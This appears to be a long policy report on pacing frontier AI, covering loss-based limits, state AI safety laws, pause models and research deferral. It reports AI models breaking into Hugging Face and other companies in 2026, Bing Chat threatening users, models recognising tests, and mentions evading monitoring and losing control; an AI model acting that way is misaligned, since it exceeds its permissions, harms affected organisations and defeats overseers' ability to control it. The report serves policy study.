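Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

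| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit alone can let through a stronger model than the one it stops. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a capability score look worse would mean selling a worse product or lying. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely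 capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might find it harder to tell whether a company that changed its training objective was cheating or doing research.

Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Four Claude models that went through later training together had misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest model to the largest, where lower is better. These scores only weakly support Kaplan's concern, because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, and the comparison doesn't include the case Kaplan fears, a small model with very heavy reinforcement learning.

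OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This is the type 2 world, which would make programme A useless. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitor models to improve too.

Researchers can partly measure how much progress a limit would miss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as the best models' capability (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less because companies would put more effort into whatever remained unrestricted.

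Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because an incomplete rule can slow progress somewhat and can be amended when companies find ways round it. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise companies would build up unused discoveries and could catch up quickly once the limit was relaxed.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people remain in that research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention on AI's share of the work and on progress in monitoring. Several measures are harder to game than one if any one of them can trigger the response. If all of them had to agree, a company could avoid the response by gaming just one.

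### Who makes sure the response happens

A better measure helps only if someone has worked out what to do when it reaches the limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that people in Washington and San Francisco like the idea of pacing AI but don't know what it would involve. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later unless someone designs and drafts the rules now. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends releasing early versions of safety practices and improving them through use, as companies do with AI products.

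Somebody also has to decide whether a company has crossed the line. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who, and suggest a reasonable third party. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who could test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this when he announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run.

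Competition makes such promises hardest to keep. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that frees a company if a rival outside the agreement is close to building a more capable model. This protects a careful company from falling behind a reckless one, but it also means that one defection could release the others. If each of five leading developers has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, there is only a 59% chance that all five do.

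Karnofsky's longer-term remedy was to move from voluntary promises to industry standards with outside audits, and then to regulation, perhaps as early as 2026. Until regulation binds every company, a company can limit its own freedom to back out of its promises. It has to be able to revise its framework, since the tests will improve and some triggers will turn out to be set at the wrong point. But it could adopt a rule that it may tighten a trigger at any time, and may loosen one only with an outside auditor's consent and before any of its models comes close to that trigger.

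## Should governments regulate AI before the evidence is strong?

A law can bind every developer, including those that would break a voluntary promise. But it is harder to revise than a company's own framework, so legislators have more reason than companies to ask for good evidence before they act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Legislators who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

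The safety report recommends no particular policy, but it shows how fast evidence goes out of date. In February 2026, it estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. By May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could complete three-hour tasks with 80% success. Pre-release tests have also become less informative because models can more often distinguish them from real use.

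David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge therefore favoured decisions that are easy to correct. His argument is mainly about technologies that become hard to change, and the safety report adds that an early law can too.

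### The case for evidence first

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, makes this case more carefully than any other recent work. It argues that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind a "highly committal" policy. A licensing system or a ban imposes costs immediately and is hard to withdraw, so it seems fair to ask its supporters to show that the danger is real.

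*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this article and several others before criticising them. Martin Casado, a partner in an investment firm, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a criminal can find a chatbot's instructions with a search engine, restricting the chatbot burdens its users and protects nobody. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add that nobody has past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from AGI, so a legislator who hears one expert say 5% and another say 50% has no track record to help choose between them.

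All of this is compatible with some government action. Bommasani and colleagues also call for evaluations, incident reporting and a registry, though Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals give regulators no particular role. The two camps also work together. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report.

### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily catch a model making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler biases often survive the training that removes those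 statements.

Companies that regulation would affect produce or fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues found that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI businesses, including Meta. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The nondisclosure is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

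Research on catastrophic risk can also be biased in the opposite direction, because funders who fear a catastrophe pay for a good deal of it. Companies do sometimes disclose bad news, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they published accounts of their models' break-ins in 2026. But they still decide how much outsiders see. Anthropic, for example, removed the most informative evidence from METR's report on its research speed.

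### Tobacco, ozone and the space shuttle

The paper also argues that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation. It presents three quotations that are hard to tell apart and asks readers to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

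However, honest doubters and people paid to express doubt may say the same things. By 1965 the evidence on smoking was strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that it causes lung cancer. People who asked for more evidence were disputing a well-supported result. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties. The tobacco case shows how an industry may behave when it has a lot of money at stake, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous AI is.

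The ozone layer is a better match, because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The treaty first required partial cuts in a few chemicals, with regular reviews, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main ones. But those governments knew from chemical theory what to measure and had a short list of substances to restrict, while AI legislators have neither a comparable theory nor such a list.

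Casper and colleagues also warn that a good record can lull engineers into a false sense of security. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. But shuttles had come back from earlier flights with damaged seals, and engineers argued against *Challenger*'s last launch the night before. Managers discounted this evidence of danger, which makes the example more useful for AI policy, because it suggests that governments should collect reports of near misses and take them seriously.

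The paper's examples of delay are tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change, all dangers that turned out to be real. It doesn't count alarms that proved false, so it can't show how often a demand for more evidence is justified.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence.

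Evidence that is much too weak to justify a licensing law can still justify a reporting rule. Suppose a licensing law would gain 30 points if a danger is real and lose 20 if it isn't. The law is worth passing only if the danger has more than a 40% chance of being real, and at 20% the law's expected payoff is −10. Suppose also that a reporting rule would lose 1 point but have an even chance of exposing a real danger within a year, when the licensing law would still gain 24. If the danger has a 20% chance of being real, the reporting rule's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.5 × 24 − 1 = 1.4 points. That payoff becomes negative if the rule has less than about a 21% chance of exposing a real danger.

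Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind. Developers would have to register their models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues argue that all this would not burden developers much, because the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. They call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but give no figures. They are probably right about the largest companies. New York's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million compliance bill would be less than 1% of their revenue. A small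 laboratory would find the same bill much harder to pay.

Another objection is that reports could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. A harder problem is that companies may stop looking for problems. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. A law that requires companies to report only what they find could make this worse, so it needs to require testing or outside access as well. Anthropic's fourth break-in went unnoticed for seven months because nobody was looking, so a reporting deadline would not have helped.

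### What California's law has revealed

*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the laws that three US states have passed on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims.

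Under California's AI safety law, developers must publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, and larger developers must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The bill sets no specific standard for the disclosures, according to a legislative analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025). A company must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

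California's AI safety law had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar break-ins. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* finds that the New York and Illinois laws would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, and that companies have to submit little more than a summary even when an incident is reportable.

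New York's definitions show how this can happen. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into a company and hurts nobody may not count. Legislators would then get much of their evidence only after people had been injured, and would not learn of near misses like the shuttle's damaged seals. If such a threshold cut the chance of exposing a real danger to 10%, the reporting rule in the earlier example would lose about half a point.

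The public will also see little of what companies do report. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. California's reports to its legislature must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Some secrecy is useful, because a detailed report could help attackers and a company may be more candid in private. US aviation combines candour with openness. Pilots have reported near misses confidentially since 1976, and NASA publishes the reports with names removed.

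Governments also need staff who can read the reports. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold, so a company may decide that hiding an embarrassing incident is worth the fine.

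Process rules can become entrenched as well. Ziosi and colleagues expect the choices California makes now, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, to shape how the state manages risk for years. They want it to get fuller information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives the reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so the line between regulators, critics and companies is thin here too.)

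OpenAI, which once fought SB 53, asked California to toughen the law in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On November 18, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Casper and colleagues hoped that process rules would lead to better-informed substantive rules, but in this case the most striking new evidence came from voluntary disclosures.

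### The US accord and the UN proposal

The latest national and international moves also ask mainly for testing, auditing and reporting.

| Measure | Binding on companies? | Main demands | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
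| US accord | No | Safety teams, outside auditors, minimum internal standards | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal | Undecided | Common baselines, shared testing methods, independent oversight | Within a year of November 2026 |

President Trump and AI executives signed the accord in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. A month later, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White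 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The audits will also provide evidence for later rules only if someone outside the companies sees the findings.

The accord does respond to the summer's break-ins. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models don't access other systems in unexpected ways. A government could reasonably make such controls compulsory now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Legislators can require a company to check that its test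 environment is sealed without first settling how large the risk of extinction is.

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The state laws don't cover near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and the safeguards needed for the risks. These baselines and safeguards could become substantive rules, depending on what countries put in them.

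A year is a short time for UN members to negotiate an agreement. If they met the deadline and Hassabis's forecast proved right, they would have one to two years to implement the framework before AGI arrived. They could start exchanging incident reports sooner, since that doesn't require them to agree on how safe a model has to be.

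## Can AI development be slowed so that learning comes first?

Companies and governments partly set the deadline, because they decide how fast to build AI. For the funder whose choice between two monitors closes after two years on average, the three-year study was worth about 9 points. If every developer stopped for a year while the study continued, the choice could close during only two of the three years, and the study would be worth about 15 points. If the researchers stopped too, the extra year would add nothing to the study's value.

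A pause therefore makes research more valuable only if people use the time to learn something that protects them later. Dickens wanted a pause mainly for problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, but most recent work concerns the risk of losing control of AI.

### What a month's pause is worth

The economist Li Gan models the 18-month period in which AI, at full speed, would go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its *hazard* is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives the overall risk:

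Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

At full speed, *H* is 1.386 and the probability is 75%.

Half of this danger comes from running powerful models and half from building stronger ones. A pause stops the building, but the existing models keep running. Meanwhile safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model by the same proportion. The net benefit of pausing is:

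Value of a month's pause = *mA* − *w*

Here *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard while paused. If a lab spends its usual 5% of computing power on safety research, *m* is 0.086, so a month's work removes about 8% of all later hazard. At the start, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.0024, because the first model is relatively weak. A month's pause then reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

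Later months of the pause reduce the danger less, because earlier months have already removed some of it. A twelve-month pause reduces it about seven and a half times as much as the first month alone. The result depends heavily on how the lab uses the time.

| During a 12-month pause at the start, the lab | Knowledge gained per month | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 0 | 76% |
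| Gives all its computing power to customers | 0.043 | 57% |
| Keeps safety research at its usual share | 0.086 | 40% |
| Moves its capability research computing to safety | 0.186 | 15% |

Gan reports the 40% and the 15%, and the other two figures follow from the same formula. All four depend on the assumption that the lab afterwards develops AI at the pace it would have anyway. A lab that only serves customers still learns something, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning, such as what staff learn by studying models in use, needs no dedicated computing. In the last row, the lab has 11 times the usual computing for safety but learns only about twice as fast, because of diminishing returns.

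These numbers depend on judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Its forecasters supplied the 18 months and the 75%, and judged that a strict system of outside risk assessment would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and sets *m* to produce the same result, so the 40% in the table is an input rather than a finding. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If it removes half as much as Gan assumes, and full speed still carries a 75% risk, the pause in the last row leaves a risk of just under 40%.

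The starting risk is equally uncertain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5–10%. If the risk were 10%, the same pause would cut it to about 1%. That is still a large improvement, but the reduction is 9 percentage points instead of 60.

### Pausing early or late

In this model, a one-month pause becomes less valuable as AI advances. With the usual share of safety research, it does more harm than good after about month 16. By then the lab is running a dangerous model during the pause, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. Moving research computing to safety delays this point by less than a month. A pause may therefore no longer help if people wait until the danger is obvious.

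One argument for delaying a pause is that researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weak ones may not apply later. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause with research computing moved to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, pausing at the start is still best. If research stays equally productive but half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is month 2, and waiting until then lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Waiting is clearly better only if both happen. The best time to start is then about month 9, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Even in that case, an immediate pause provides most of the benefit.

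The effect of a pause also depends on what the lab does afterwards. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that resumes after a year can repeat its old research programme with an eighth of its computing instead of half. Gan's preferred policy is to keep to the old pace and put some or all of the spare computing into safety. A lab could instead use it to catch up. Even this can reduce the risk, because the lab spends less time running each dangerous model. But this result assumes that a step up in capability is no more dangerous when a lab takes it quickly. Many people fear that a stockpile of unused chips and ideas would cause a dangerous, sudden jump when the pause ended.

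### Bostrom's advice to hurry, then pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends nearly the reverse. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

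If people have 40 years left on average and successful AI would give them 1,400, launching it now raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. But if AI added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When people can also wait for AI to become safer, the best delay depends on the risk at the start and on how fast safety research reduces it. The copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong includes these results for the simplest version of the model:

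| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delay is short if research is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Gan's usual rate of learning, which falls between the last two rows, removes about 64% of later danger in a year. At that rate, and with an initial risk near 80%, even someone who cared only about people alive today should want to wait about 2 to 4.5 years.

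Bostrom's advice to hurry comes from a later version of the model, in which the speed of safety research changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can only work on weaker substitutes. Once they have AGI, they can probe it, restrain it and use it to help with the research, so progress is very fast for weeks or months and still fast for about a year, then slows down. In this model, the best strategy is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

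Bostrom and Gan differ most over the danger of a powerful model that nobody has fully deployed. In Bostrom's main calculations, the harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, about 2.5% a year. In Gan's, running the final model at the end of the full-speed path carries about a 45% chance of losing control within a month. Bostrom's late pause makes sense only if developers can contain a finished AGI, because otherwise it comes at the worst time. The break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests are a reason to doubt that they can.

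A late pause also requires someone to hold back AGI when it is ready to sell and competitors may be close behind. Bostrom thinks company leaders or governments may have more control over that decision than over how fast AGI arrives. They may, but they would also face the strongest temptation to go ahead.

The other main objection is that future generations count too. If they do, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and a much longer delay could be worth it. Bostrom accepts this. A footnote cites his 2003 argument that very long delays can be best if future people count, and the LessWrong copy opens with a warning that the paper leaves this view out.

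Bostrom's paper doesn't recommend a particular policy, since nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence. It lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. Governments might need intrusive powers to enforce the pause, or a short moratorium might gradually become a permanent ban. Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

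### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Bostrom also finds that a rule based on safety test results does better than a date fixed in advance. A speed limit can also respond to evidence, without stopping development. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a government regulating a company whose technology nobody can withdraw once it has spread. In their model, people learn about the dangers partly by using the technology more and partly as time passes. The company may know more than the government, and it either gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

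The government works out how far it would take the technology itself by each date, given what it knows, and sets that as a cap on the company. As evidence arrives, it raises the cap or leaves it unchanged. The company pays no penalty below the cap and can go as slowly as it likes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the company knows. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so when it chooses to stay below the limit, it has usually seen something worrying or wants to find out more. Society then does at least as well as if the government had controlled the technology directly. The speed limit is also the only rule with an equally good worst case that the government would never have a reason to abandon halfway. That matters because a company that expects the government to give in has little reason to slow down.

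The same result holds if extra time lets people build safeguards as well as learn. But the proof assumes that the government can measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit. It also doesn't show where the limit should be, which is the hard part of using capability limits as triggers.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing the break-ins. A precaution can also be reasonable even if the danger doesn't materialise, so the past three years don't settle whether the letter was a mistake.

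### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI developers to slow their progress and "make wise use of the time we gain". On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

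Anthropic has delayed one training run, but this will probably have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because the company is continuing its research and can start the run in January with better methods. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

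Gan's figures suggest that a lab that stopped all development for six weeks at the start of the period, but kept up its usual safety research, would cut the risk from 75% to about 71%. A stop of two or three days would cut it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

However, Anthropic can learn more about safety without delaying anything. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment and other safety projects. If these people find lasting ways to make models safer, the risk falls even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Their work could easily matter more than the delay.

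Outsiders can't yet tell how well Anthropic is using the time. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably produce a whistleblower. After Anthropic's temporary slowdowns in the summer, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing and that companies have to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls.

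Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period that Gan models, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. They explain that the delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

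These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

### How much time rivals allow

Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he favours slowing it down instead. He considers even a six-week delay a significant loss, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

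One commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained this position with an example. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds superintelligence first, and its rivals have a 60% chance. Suppose also that a pause would raise the careful company's chance to 90%. If it has a probability *r* of losing the lead while it pauses, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

90(1 − *r*) + 60*r* = 90 − 30*r*

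Pausing alone helps only if *r* is below one in three. If all the companies pause together, the leader keeps its lead and its rivals may become safer too. The calculation is less reassuring if every company thinks it is the careful one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training, so companies do sometimes pause on their own. But they want help with longer slowdowns. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research. The signatories argue that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

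Anthropic suggested in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company really wanted to slow down. Gan points out that inspectors can detect large amounts of computing and tell training a model from running it, but will find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. It would therefore be easier for rivals to verify that a lab had stopped training than to verify that it was using the pause to make AI safer.

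Rivals also limit how much safety a government can promise. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan therefore lets each stage of AI development arrive at most 12 months late, and asks whether a government could also keep the total hazard below about 5% a month. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

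The extra year gives the government 30 months instead of the usual 18. If research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, a lab cannot keep both promises under any policy. At 69% or more, it can keep both by working only on safety for the first year and then putting all its spare computing into safety. At exactly 69%, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Studying how much safety research reduces the danger could therefore be very valuable, because it would help a government decide whether a year is enough.

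Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Gan's figures partly support this. A lab that paused once, at the start, and kept the usual share of its research on safety would have to wait almost four years to bring the risk down to 5%. If it moved its research computing to safety, it would still need about 19 months.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. The plan risks some of that lead for a chance of a much longer pause, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely China is to agree. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with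 China on AI safety, while keeping its export controls. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

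## Which questions can be left to later researchers with better AI?

Slowing AI would give today's researchers more time to answer their questions. Another option is *deferral*, which means leaving some questions to later researchers who will have better AI. People on forums usually call this "punting".

### Why work done now may be swamped

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain the idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) using drug discovery. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, someone who searches for them by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives and its results far exceed theirs.

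Suppose ten people spend three years on a question, doing 30 person-years of work. If research capacity then becomes 100 times larger, their successors can do the same amount of work in 11 days. The first group's work therefore brings the answer forward by 11 days if the decision that depends on it is ten years away, but it is the only work available if the decision is due at the end of the three years.

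Diminishing returns don't justify doing the work early. If each doubling of the total effort adds the same benefit, an extra year of work adds about 34 times as much to a total of 30 years as to a total of 1,030. Later researchers will also know what the problem looks like, so they will be less affected by what Ord called nearsightedness.

Deferring a question helps only if researchers have something better to do in the meantime. They do in AI strategy, the study of how the world should handle advanced AI, because the field has more open questions than researchers. Someone who puts off a distant question can spend the time on one that somebody has to decide soon.

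Even deep into an intelligence explosion, people would have a reason to defer questions, because waiting a little longer would bring more and better research. The waiting ends only when a decision has to be made, so before researchers defer a question, they need at least a rough idea of when that will be and some confidence that better AI will arrive in time to help.

### What people need to know first

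In *Which questions can't we punt* (February 2026), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar built a research agenda on this argument. They give priority to an early period that ends a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that the period will end about five years after the post (early 2031), with a range of 1.5 to 15 years (August 2027 to early 2041).

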